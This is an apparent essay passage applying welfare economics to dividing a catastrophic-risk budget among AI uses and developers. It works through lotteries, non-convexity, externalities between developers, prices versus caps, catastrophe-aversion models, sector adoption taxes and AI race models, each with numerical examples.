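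With 5 units, the society could roll a die and run A unless it comes up six. The expected benefit is 5/6 × 90 = 75 points, compared with 47.5 from giving all 5 units to B. The expected risk is 5/6 × 6 = 5 units, which equals the budget.

There seems to be no published work on whether a society that caps catastrophic risk could accept the lottery. If the cap applies to the probability of catastrophe judged before the roll, the lottery stays within the cap. Its chance of catastrophe is about 0.4985%, compared with 0.4988% for taking 5 units for certain. The two are almost equal because the budget is small. With large budgets, the society would have to average probabilities rather than hazards. A coin toss between no risk and 1,022 units has the same expected hazard as a certain 511 units, but its chance of catastrophe is 32% instead of 40%.

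Five times out of six, the roll leaves the society knowingly running 6 units of risk under a cap of 5. If the cap was a promise that AI would never impose more than 5 units on anyone, the society has then broken it. The result is also hard to enforce. If the die comes up six, A's developer and would-be patients will ask for another roll, and a society that keeps rolling until A wins has accepted 6 units.

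Another reason to doubt that many societies would want the lottery is that someone who weighs expected benefits against expected harms doesn't need it. If a unit of risk does less than 15 points of harm, they would run A for certain, and if it does more, they wouldn't run A at all. The lottery appeals only to people who hold firmly to a cap on the overall probability and don't mind how much risk they run once the die has landed, which is a coherent but narrow position.

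Pooling budgets over time achieves some of the same gain without rolling a die. If the society has 5 units for each of two decades and uses them separately, it gets 47.5 points in each, or 95 in total. With a single budget of 10 units, it could run A once and give B 2 units in each decade, for 134 points. One decade would then carry 8 units, which some people would object to, but the total risk over the twenty years would stay within the cap.

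Drawing lots is also less controversial when every possible outcome respects the cap. If two identical developers each need 6 units and the budget is 10, a coin toss gives each an equal chance. The toss doesn't raise the total, but it may be fairer than letting an official pick.

### Many small uses and a few large ones

The Shapley–Folkman lemma, which economists have long known, implies that gaps like these matter little when there are many small uses.

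We can see why by replacing each benefit curve with its *concave cover*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. A's cover rises in a straight line from 0 points at no risk to 90 points at 6 units, then stays flat. The equimarginal rule works again on these covers, and the total benefit it gives is an upper limit on what the society can get. For the 5-unit budget, that limit is 75 points, the same as the lottery's expected benefit.

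The lemma implies that, with one budget, the covered problem has a best solution in which at most one use sits at a point where its cover is higher than its real curve. All the other uses are at points they can reach. Udell and Boyd (2014) build on this in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* to show that the best real split falls short of the upper limit by no more than the largest gap between any single use's cover and its curve, however many uses there are.

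The effect is easy to see if we break A into smaller projects. Suppose n identical projects together need 6 units and yield 90 points, and each is still all or nothing. With B available for any leftover risk and a budget of 5 units, the best totals are:

| Number of projects | Best total | Shortfall from 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 67.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
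| 5 | 74.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 74.9 | 0.1 |

With a hundred projects, the society can run 83 of them and lose almost nothing. Most of the improvement comes by the fourth or fifth project. This may offer only limited reassurance for an industry with a handful of leading developers, because the result depends partly on B making good use of the leftover risk. Without B, two projects would yield only 45 points and five would yield 72.

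It also matters that each project is small compared with the budget. Udell and Boyd give an example in which every use needs one full unit and the budget is slightly less than one, so the society gets nothing however many uses there are. Similarly, if every frontier developer needed 6 units to do anything worthwhile, a 5-unit budget would be useless regardless of the number of developers.

An equal split can produce no benefit in such cases. Suppose ten developers each need one unit and the budget is 9.5. Giving each of them 0.95 yields nothing, while giving nine of them a full unit and the tenth the remaining half yields nine-tenths of the possible benefit. In the covered problem the two splits look equally good, because the covers are straight lines. Udell and Boyd use a version of this example to show that a planner must look for solutions at the corners, where as many uses as possible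 get either everything they need or nothing.

Separate budgets for different levels of harm weaken the guarantee because the possible loss is the sum of the largest gaps, one for each budget that binds. With three developers and three binding budgets, that sum includes every developer's gap, so the guarantee gives no information about how well they can share the risk.

*Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (Dey and Xu, 2026) proves a stronger result for large numbers of uses. The older bounds leave a constant gap, which becomes small only relative to a growing total. Dey and Xu show that the gap itself shrinks to zero if enough of the uses have smooth curves. Roughly, when one use is stuck at a threshold, a thousand others can each give up a thousandth of what it needs, and if their curves are smooth, these small adjustments cost barely more than the going price. Dey and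 Xu interpret the gap as a measure of how far market prices fail, so competitive prices would work in a large enough economy with smooth curves, despite the non-convexity.

Frontier AI has few developers, and their benefit curves may well have jumps, so this result is of little help there. A regulator might do better by dividing the budget among products and deployments, of which there are many more. That would help with decisions such as who may use a model and for what, but not much with a training run that is worth doing only at full scale.

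### When one developer makes another more dangerous

Even when each use has a convex risk curve, unlike in the examples so far, a strong enough interaction between uses can make the combined problem non-convex. William Baumol and David Bradford argued in 1972 that this happens with pollution. Suppose smoke from a power station dirties the washing at a nearby laundry. If there is a lot of smoke, the town may do better with only one of the two businesses than with a mixture, and a search for the best mixture may find the worst one. Smog is a real example of such an interaction, because cutting one of the gases that form it can at first make it worse.

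The same can happen with interacting risks. Suppose two developers would create x and y units of risk on their own, but together they create x + y + kxy, where k measures how much each makes the other more dangerous. Both have B's benefit curve, and the budget is 10 units. If k is 0, an equal split yields 95 points, compared with 70 for giving everything to one developer. If k is 1, an equal split allows each developer only about 2.3 units, because the interaction uses up the rest of the budget. The split then yields 50 points, while giving everything to one developer still yields 70.

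Once k passes roughly 0.28, splitting the risk equally is worse than giving it all to one developer, and once k reaches 0.5, no split is better than giving it all to one. At k = 1, there are two local optima, one with all the risk given to each developer, and a society that makes only small changes can get stuck at the worse one. Suppose the first developer's benefits are one and a half times as large as the second's, so that giving all the risk to the first would yield 105 points, while giving it all to the second yields 70. If the second now has all the risk, letting the first create a small amount would gain 18 points per unit. To stay within the budget, the second would have to give up 11 times as much risk, worth 2 points per unit, so the move would lose 22 points for every 18 it gained. The society would therefore reject the move and stay at 70 points.

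More generally, Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, explain that strong harmful externalities, which are unpriced costs imposed on others, can leave a society with many separate local optima. Where returns are constant, even a minor harmful externality can do this. In the example with two developers, if each unit yielded the same benefit as the last, concentrating all the risk in one developer would be best for any k above zero. Baumol and Oates add that taxes can move an economy around the set of things it can produce but can't change the shape of that set, and that prices may even steer the economy away from the best point.

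In 1972 David Starrett raised a different objection to Arrow's markets for the harm that each polluter does to each victim, which applies even if those markets have plenty of traders. A firm that suffers from pollution can close down, and then more pollution costs it nothing. If the price of the right to pollute is above zero, the firm would want to close and sell an unlimited number of rights. If the price is zero, polluters would want more rights than the victims would willingly sell. So there may be no price at which supply equals demand.

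Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in Arrovian Markets and a Coasian Solution to the Problem of Externalities*, reply that the fundamental non-convexity comes from the structure of Arrovian markets, not from externalities as such. When their model explicitly includes property rights, the non-convexity is no longer fundamental, and markets can again reach efficient outcomes. Papandreou (2000), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, goes further and denies that harmful externalities have any special link with non-convexity. On this view, Baumol and Bradford's result depends on a particular way of making an externality more intense, which would make even ordinary production sets non-convex.

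The reply to Starrett seems convincing for a risk budget, because nobody can sell an unlimited number of permits if the regulator issues only ten. But it does less to answer Baumol and Bradford. A society with two developers and k = 1 still has two local optima when permits are well defined, whatever we call the source of the problem.

Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, reconciles the two sides by asking whether production creates the harmful thing. Firms create pollution as a by-product, so the non-convexities that disappear in Boyd and Conley's model, where production doesn't create the corresponding good, remain, and a tax may lead to an inefficient outcome. Catastrophic risk seems closer to the pollution case. Murty finds that combining price and quantity signals with a unanimity requirement restores efficiency, but it is hard to imagine everyone an AI catastrophe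 could kill agreeing on how to divide the risk.

### A price or a limit

A regulator who knew every curve could often get the same result by setting either a price or a limit. Weitzman (1974) asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* which is better when the regulator has to choose before knowing the costs. For AI risk, the main uncertainty is how much developers would benefit from more risk.

Let c be the rate at which marginal benefit falls with each extra unit of risk, e the rate at which marginal harm rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about marginal benefit. The expected advantage of a tax over a limit is then

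σ²(c − e) / 2c².

The limit is better whenever marginal harm rises more steeply than marginal benefit falls. A larger error makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is better.

The smooth versions of A and B from the previous section together take 10 units of risk at a price of 8. Both marginal benefits may turn out either 3 points higher or 3 points lower than the regulator expects, with equal probability. With a tax of 8, total risk is either 14.5 or 5.5 units. With a limit of ten permits, total risk stays at 10 units and the price moves to 11 or 5. If marginal harm is 8 at 10 units and rises by 0.1 per unit, the tax is better by about 6 points. If it rises by 4 per unit, the limit is better by about 34 points.

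Weitzman's extreme case is a curve with a sharp bend, where missing the target even slightly causes a large loss. One example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but it would be better than offering a price and getting too few. Another example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

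This supports a limit on AI risk, but only indirectly. If the severity of a catastrophe is fixed, each unit of hazard adds about the same expected harm, so e is close to zero and the formula favours a tax. The bend could return in two ways. A society may regard any risk above its cap as unacceptable, which puts the bend at the cap by definition. Or the regulator may control something other than hazard, such as computing power, and hazard may rise abruptly once a model passes some level of capability. A tax on computing power that was slightly too low could then let developers go well past that level.

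Weitzman also considers the case where errors in estimating marginal benefit and marginal harm are correlated. Powerful models may turn out to be both more useful and more dangerous than expected, for the same reasons. Developers under a tax on computing power would then use more of it just when doing so is more dangerous than expected. Even with e at zero, the limit does better than the tax if each unexpected point of marginal benefit tends to come with more than half a point of unexpected marginal harm.

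A tax leads the firms that benefit most from risk to take more of it, and this advantage over fixed quotas grows with the number of independent firms. Weitzman shows that the advantage disappears if all the firms use similar technology and their costs move together, because they then behave like one producer. A few frontier developers with similar methods are closer to that case.

Tradable permits let risk move between developers while the total stays fixed. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can outperform tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Trading a risk of blackouts in Texas for a risk of blackouts in Kenya would therefore need more care than trading two equal chances of human extinction, which are nearly perfect substitutes.

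### Comparing whole allocations

When the marginal test fails, the society has to compare whole allocations. It lists the possible allocations, works out the total benefit and total risk of each, rules out those that exceed the budget, and picks the best remaining one. The goal hasn't changed. Chavas, in *Coase Revisited*, finds that efficient management of externalities means maximising the aggregate, even with non-convexity and transaction costs.

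Calculating the best allocation is the easy part. With five developers and a budget of 511 units, a computer can find the best way to split each possible total between two developers, then add the third, and so on, which takes about half a million additions. If the developers' risks interact, this shortcut no longer works, but testing ten activity levels for each developer requires checking only 100,000 combinations.

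Once the society has decided which thresholds to cross, it can still use the equimarginal rule to divide the remaining risk among the smooth uses, equalising their margins. With five developers and one threshold each, there are at most 32 cases to check. The concave covers also give an upper limit, and the society can stop searching once an allocation reaches it. With 10 units, the limit for A and B is 130 points, and the split of 6 and 4 reaches it, so no other allocation can be better.

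Thresholds make the necessary information much harder to get. To apply the marginal test, a regulator needs to know only how a small change in risk would affect each use, and small trials can help to show that. But a trial that gave A five units would not reveal the 90 points to be gained at six. The regulator would have to rely on forecasts of what an unbuilt model could do.

Errors in these forecasts can also do far more damage than errors about smooth curves. In the earlier example, overestimating B's starting marginal benefit by 25% reduced the total by about 1%. If A needs 7 units and the regulator gives it only 6, A yields nothing, and the society gets 40 points instead of 121.5. If the regulator instead sets aside 7 units when A needs only 6, the society gets 121.5 points instead of 130. A use with an uncertain threshold should therefore probably get either nothing or a little more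 than it seems to need.

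## Economic models of large catastrophes and of AI adoption

The examples so far measured benefits in points, and each point was worth the same no matter how many the society already had. This is reasonable for projects that barely change the economy. But AI might make people several times richer, a catastrophe might make them much poorer, and an extra dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor. The value of one project then depends on which others go ahead.

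### Why a society might avert only one of two catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck asked in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) which catastrophes a society should pay to avert when it faces several. In one of their simplest examples, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a known future date unless the society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption both today and at that date. Consumption starts at 1. Welfare is minus the sum of 1/C for the two periods, where C is consumption, so a loss reduces welfare more when people are already poor.

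- If the society averts neither, consumption is 1 now and 0.25 later, and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.
- If it averts one, consumption is 0.65 now and 0.325 later, and welfare is −4.62.
- If it averts both, consumption is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 in both periods, and welfare is −4.73.

The society should therefore avert exactly one. Yet each catastrophe looks worth averting when considered alone, because people would give up 40% of their consumption to avert it while the other remains a threat, and averting it costs only 35%. Once they have averted one, they would give up only a third of what they have left to avert the other. Each disaster is more important to avert while the other remains a threat, because it could strike people whom the other had already made poor.

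The equimarginal argument assumes that benefits are separable, and that assumption fails here. The value of averting one catastrophe depends on what will be done about the other, so ranking projects one at a time by benefit and cost can give the wrong answer.

In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes strike at random and can recur. The society should choose the set of projects that maximises

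(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s),

where B and K are a project's benefit and cost in terms of utility. Benefits add, but costs multiply. Suppose that averting a large catastrophe would cost a third of consumption and people would pay half, while two smaller ones would each cost 20% and people would pay 37.5% for each. Averting the large one alone scores 1.33, and averting a small one alone scores 1.28. Averting all three scores 1.37. The best plan, at 1.41, is to avert the two small ones and put up with the large one. A society that started with the best single project and then looked for additions would never find this plan.

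How much the interdependence matters depends on *risk aversion*, which in these models measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, which economists call log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. At 2 it cuts the value to a quarter, and at 3 to an eighth. The examples above use 2. With log utility the interdependence disappears, so the society can judge each catastrophe by itself.

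Splitting large projects into many small ones smooths out jumps, as in the previous section, but it doesn't make the projects independent. If a society faces many small catastrophes, and averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, it should avert 17 of them at a risk aversion of 2, 9 at 3 and 6 at 4.

Martin and Pindyck also applied very rough figures to seven real dangers. At a risk aversion of 2, the society should avert five of them, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At a risk aversion of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes, although averting any one of those three would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

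The equimarginal principle holds in a modified form. If the society can reduce each catastrophe's likelihood by degrees, at steadily rising cost, then the best plan has the same ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost for every catastrophe. But this ratio equals 1 plus the total benefit of everything the society averts, so each further reduction in one catastrophe's likelihood raises the ratio required for the others. For a fixed total sacrifice, the best plan is the one with the largest sum of benefits. In this model, then, the interdependence affects how much the society should do in total, but not how it should divide a fixed total.

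Martin and Pindyck show that their main results also hold for projects that make good events more likely. Suppose two AI uses would each double consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption relative to its starting level. Utility rises from −1 to −0.5 with one use and to −0.25 with both, so the second use adds half as much as the first. But if the benefits are certain and every use raises the same total consumption, the division of the risk budget that yields the most consumption also yields the most welfare. A regulator could then compare the uses in dollars and ignore utility. This shortcut fails if some uses produce goods and others save lives.

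### Counting lost lives

A sequel, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2020; published in a journal in 2021), adds deaths to the model. Its catastrophes include recessions that permanently lower everyone's consumption and pandemics that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. The paper values deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, which scales up what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If that value is seven times lifetime consumption and risk aversion is 2, a death counts as much as a living person losing 88% of their consumption.

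The value of averting one danger still depends on whether the other is averted. In one calibration, with a risk aversion of 3, people would pay about 9.5% of consumption to avert pandemics that strike every 50 years on average and are typically about as deadly as the 1918 flu. If society also averted recessions, preventing pandemics would be worth about a third less, or roughly 6.3% of consumption. A pandemic programme that cost 8% would therefore be worthwhile only if the recessions continued.

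The sequel weakens the earlier result in one respect. The formula in which benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because a pandemic kills some people and spares others, and the model counts the two groups' welfare at different levels of consumption. The society therefore has to calculate the welfare of every combination, and the ordinary rule is no longer guaranteed to divide a fixed total correctly.

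### Which sectors should adopt AI first

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) comes closer to the problem of dividing AI risk among uses. It models an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster but may be harmful. If it is, a disaster strikes at a random date, and some of the sectors already using the new technology can't switch back to the old one.

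Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology if

αN − O > μ × a × η × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the productivity gain. O is what the old technology produces, N is the quality of the new one, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster:

- μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and a is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, so μ × a is the chance of a disaster per year.
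- η is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
- The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. The part with O is the output it could have had from the old technology. The other part is the damage the new technology does each year, δN, beyond what it produces.
- Dividing by ρ − g turns a yearly amount that grows at rate g into a value today, where ρ is the discount rate.

In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's calibrations, the old and new technologies start out equally productive, then improve by 2% and 2.6% a year. The probability that the new technology is harmful starts at 20% and falls to 5.3% after 30 years without a disaster. By then, the new technology produces about 20% more than the old. A sector whose damages would be twice its output should adopt the new technology at that point, because its expected loss is 18% of the old technology's output, less than the gain, but with damages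 of three times output the expected loss rises to 29% and the sector should wait.

Each sector either adopts or doesn't, so there is no margin within a sector to equalise. If sectors differ only in the damage they could do, the gain is the same in all of them and the expected loss rises steadily with damage. The gain therefore exceeds the expected loss only in sectors below a certain level of damage. After 30 years this cut-off is about 2.2 times output. Because each sector is a tiny part of the economy, the gain and the expected loss are almost exactly equal in the sector at the cut-off, which is as close to equal margins as all-or-nothing choices allow.

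Acemoglu and Lensman can judge sectors one at a time because they assume that society is risk-neutral and adds up output minus damage. This rules out the interdependence in Martin and Pindyck's work. They also assume that the probability of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors adopt. An extra sector increases only the damage if a disaster happens, so the model is about how to divide exposure to a disaster among sectors. A society that capped total expected damage would admit sectors in the same order, and the size of the cap would determine the cut-off.

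### Learning and irreversibility

Waiting is useful in this model because no news is good news. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, and a sector that hasn't adopted yet can't get stuck. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the adoption condition gives these shares of sectors:

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the technology is harmful | Best share of sectors, new technology growing at 2.6% | Best share of sectors, new technology growing at 3.8% |
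|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. More surprisingly, after the early years it is slower for a technology that improves faster. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so delay sacrifices little. The abstract of the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), limits this finding to cases where the damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

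The case for delay depends entirely on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back immediately, η and the right side of the condition would both be zero, and every sector should adopt AI as soon as it is more productive. Human extinction is the opposite extreme, but the model doesn't fit it well because extinction would also end the sectors that had never adopted AI.

The case also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, because the harms come to light sooner. According to the working paper of the same title, this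 argument is stronger if adoption is reversible.

The better assumption probably depends on the harm. A few schools can try AI tutors to see whether they make pupils lazy, and stop if they do. No one can safely run such a trial of an AI takeover, although smaller incidents may give some warning. This suggests allocating a little of the risk budget early to uses of AI that are informative and can be undone, and holding back on uses that can't be undone.

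### Firms that adopt in the wrong order

Firms consider only the damage they would suffer themselves. They apply the same cut-off as society, but to this private damage, so they adopt too early. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, private damage is the square root of the total damage to society. After 30 years, firms would then have adopted the technology in about 92% of sectors instead of 29%.

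Sectors can also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Suppose that AI in social media could do damage of 4 times output, of which the companies would bear 1.2, and that AI in accounting could do damage of 2 times output, of which the firms would bear 1.5. Social media companies would adopt AI before accounting firms, although the opposite order would be better.

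Any uniform tax on using AI that is high enough to keep social media companies from adopting it also stops accounting firms, where AI is less dangerous. After 30 years, stopping social media companies would take a tax of at least 11% of the old technology's output, but accounting firms would give up AI at 7.5%. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can achieve the best outcome only if private and social damages rise together, so that firms already adopt in the right order.

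A tax specific to each sector works in every case. It should equal the expected damage that firms ignore,

μ × a × η × (δ − γ)N/(ρ − g_N),

where γ is the private damage. In the example, this is about 6% for accounting, which then still adopts, and 32% for social media, which waits. If learning is fast enough, the taxes eventually fall to zero as the technology proves safe.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a single price on risk produces the best split, because Acemoglu and Lensman's uniform tax is on AI use, not on risk. It is the same for every sector that uses AI, however dangerous the use. If η is the same everywhere, their sector-specific taxes all charge the same rate per unit of ignored damage. So a single price is enough if the regulator can measure the damage, but not if it can only observe who uses AI.

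Acemoglu and Lensman recognise that the information needed for sector-specific taxes may be hard to get, so they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the rest from using AI until a set date. They show that if firms ignore part of the damage in every sector, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. Unlike a uniform tax, a sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. The regulator only has to know which sectors are above the damage cutoff. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone.

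### How the utility function sets the price of risk

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a risk-neutral society, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much depends on such assumptions. In Jones's model, a society chooses how many years to run AI, and each year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. The risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent at first to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and the society should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

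With log utility, the ratio rises so slowly that the society should keep using AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society shouldn't use AI at all under any of the three assumptions.

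The same utility functions give a price for each unit of risk. The table shows the permanent rise in consumption that would justify one more unit, or about a 0.1% chance of extinction:

| Level of consumption | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's US average | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Twice that | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Ten times that | 0.8% | 7.4% | No rise is enough |

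The three give the same results for today because Jones fits each of them to the same value of life. They give different results for a much richer society, and nobody has data on one. When risk aversion is above 1, utility has an upper limit, however much people consume. At ten times today's consumption and a risk aversion of 3, people are so close to that limit that no further consumption would make up for another 0.1% chance of extinction.

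The functions also give implausible results for the poor. With Jones's numbers, a risk aversion of 2 implies that living on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than being dead, and a risk aversion of 3 raises that threshold to about $11,000. Many people live on much less and clearly prefer being alive. This is a reason to distrust any single utility function that covers everything from poverty to extreme wealth, whichever risk aversion it uses.

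For decisions at today's level of consumption, the choice of risk aversion matters much less. In Jones (2025), spending to reduce extinction risk is optimal when the welfare people lose by consuming a dollar less equals the welfare they gain from the lower risk that dollar buys. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending one full year's output would remove half of that half. With Jones's risk aversion of 2, optimal spending is 15.8% of output a year. Solving the same equation with a risk aversion of 1 gives about 18%, and with 3 about 14%.

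Other assumptions matter more. Halving the value of a life from $10 million to $5 million lowers the optimal level of spending to 8.3%. The average optimum is 8.1% across ten million simulations that vary the risk and the returns to spending, but in a third of them the optimum is zero, mostly because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Martin and Pindyck warn that applying the usual value of a life to everyone at once probably overstates what a society would pay. Doing so values the US population at about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years.

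The utility function can also change how a society should divide its risk budget. In a second model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI carries a one-off risk of extinction and raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It may also halve the death rate. With nearly log utility, the faster growth alone would justify a risk of 35%, or 431 units, and halving the death rate would justify another 418. At a risk aversion of 3, the growth would justify only 19 units, but the longer lives would still justify another 289. Longer lives are worth about as much risk as faster growth in the first case and about 15 times as much in the second. Two regulators with the same risk budget and forecasts could therefore disagree about how to divide that budget between medical research and making goods cheaper.

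## Models of developers whose risks depend on one another

In most of the examples so far, a single society divided the risk. In practice, AI developers decide for themselves, and one developer's actions can change how dangerous the others are. The earlier two-developer example showed that such an interaction can make an equal split worse than giving one developer everything.

### An interaction that can go either way

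Suppose two developers carry out x_1 and x_2 units of activity, each worth 10 points, and their total risk is

x_1 + x_2 + c·x_1·x_2,

with a limit of 10 units. The number c does the same job as k in the earlier example, but it can also be negative, in which case each developer makes the other safer.

If c is 0.2, an even split allows each developer 3.66 units of activity and yields 73.2 points in total, less than the 100 points one developer could produce alone with 10 units. If c is −0.05, an even split allows 5.86 units each and yields 117.2 points, more than one developer could produce alone.

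The even split passes the marginal test in both cases. One more unit of activity by the first developer adds 1 + c·x_2 units to the total risk, so its marginal benefit per unit of risk is 10/(1 + c·x_2). This is 5.8 points for both developers when c is 0.2 and 14.1 points when c is −0.05. Two identical developers with equal shares always have the same marginal benefit per unit of risk, so passing the test is no evidence that the split is good.

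If total activity is fixed, its division between the two developers affects risk only through the product x_1·x_2, which is largest when the two are equal and zero when one developer does everything. If c is positive, the product adds to the risk, so concentrating activity in one developer is better. If c is negative, the product reduces the risk, so an even split is better.

A regulator who overlooked the interaction would give each developer 5 units. If c were 0.2, the true total would be 15 units, 50% more than the society agreed to. If c were −0.05, the total would be 8.75 units, leaving 1.25 units of the budget unused.

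### What would make c positive or negative

Racing makes c positive, because a developer may cut short its testing when it expects a rival to release a model soon.

Shared safety research makes c negative. If one developer finds a better way to test models and publishes it, every other developer's models become safer too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as close to a public good, because its results are ideas that others can easily copy. The paper suggests that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because much of the gain goes to their competitors.

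Overlapping dangers, such as a flaw that both developers share, also make c negative. If each developer creates 5 units of risk through the same flaw, the total is 5 units rather than 10, so c is −0.2. Such overlap is less welcome than shared research, because fixing the flaw at only one developer wouldn't reduce the total.

There seems to be no published estimate of c for AI developers. All three effects could operate at once, and their balance might change as a race tightens. The division of the budget therefore depends on c, whose sign is uncertain.

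### Rivals' responses and captured prizes

Even if a regulator knew c, a developer's own accounts would be a poor guide to its marginal benefit per unit of risk. For example, in the even split with c at 0.2, the first developer would count a gain of 10 points and 1 unit of added risk from one more unit of activity.

The total risk rises by 1.73 units, because the extra activity also makes the rival more dangerous. Suppose the rival then skips some tests, which benefits nobody and adds another half a unit, bringing the total increase to 2.23 units. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 points come from customers who would otherwise have bought an equally good model from the rival. Those 6 points move from one company to another, so society gains only the other 4. The true marginal benefit is 4/2.23, or about 1.8 points per unit of risk.

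If permits covered only each developer's own risk, this developer would pay up to 10 points for a permit that is worth 1.8 points to society. A market in such permits would tend to allocate risk to the developer best at taking customers from rivals. A cap on every developer's true hazard would at least block the rival's response, because the rival would need permits for the risk added by skipping tests, but this works only if someone notices that it skipped them.

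### A race to skip precautions

Formal models of this problem largely go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

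The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain equals the loss when

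s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, as they mind losing more, and as skill matters less compared with corner-cutting.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. With μ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
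| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so the danger is greatest when the race is close. This complicates a risk budget, which requires someone to measure each developer's capability. However, the teams in the model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they learn to slow down together.

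Sharing the winner's profits reduces the chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner donates half and the teams value the donations as much as their own profits, effective enmity halves. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 42% to 23%.

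Teams may want to sign such a pledge out of self-interest. Suppose they value money they donate 60% as much as money they keep. The chance of disaster still falls to 28%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, because the lower risk more than makes up for the smaller prize. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### Why a larger catastrophe may deter nobody

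One might expect developers to hold back if the catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. Two players compete to deploy an artificial general intelligence worth V, and deployment costs I. It is safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D, whoever deployed it. If the loser gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

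- for the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D.

A player deploys first if leading has a higher payoff than following. The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

For example, suppose the loser gets nothing, the AI is safe with probability 80%, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Each player would rather lead than follow once the AI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the AI is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the region would extend from 12.5 to about 2,500.

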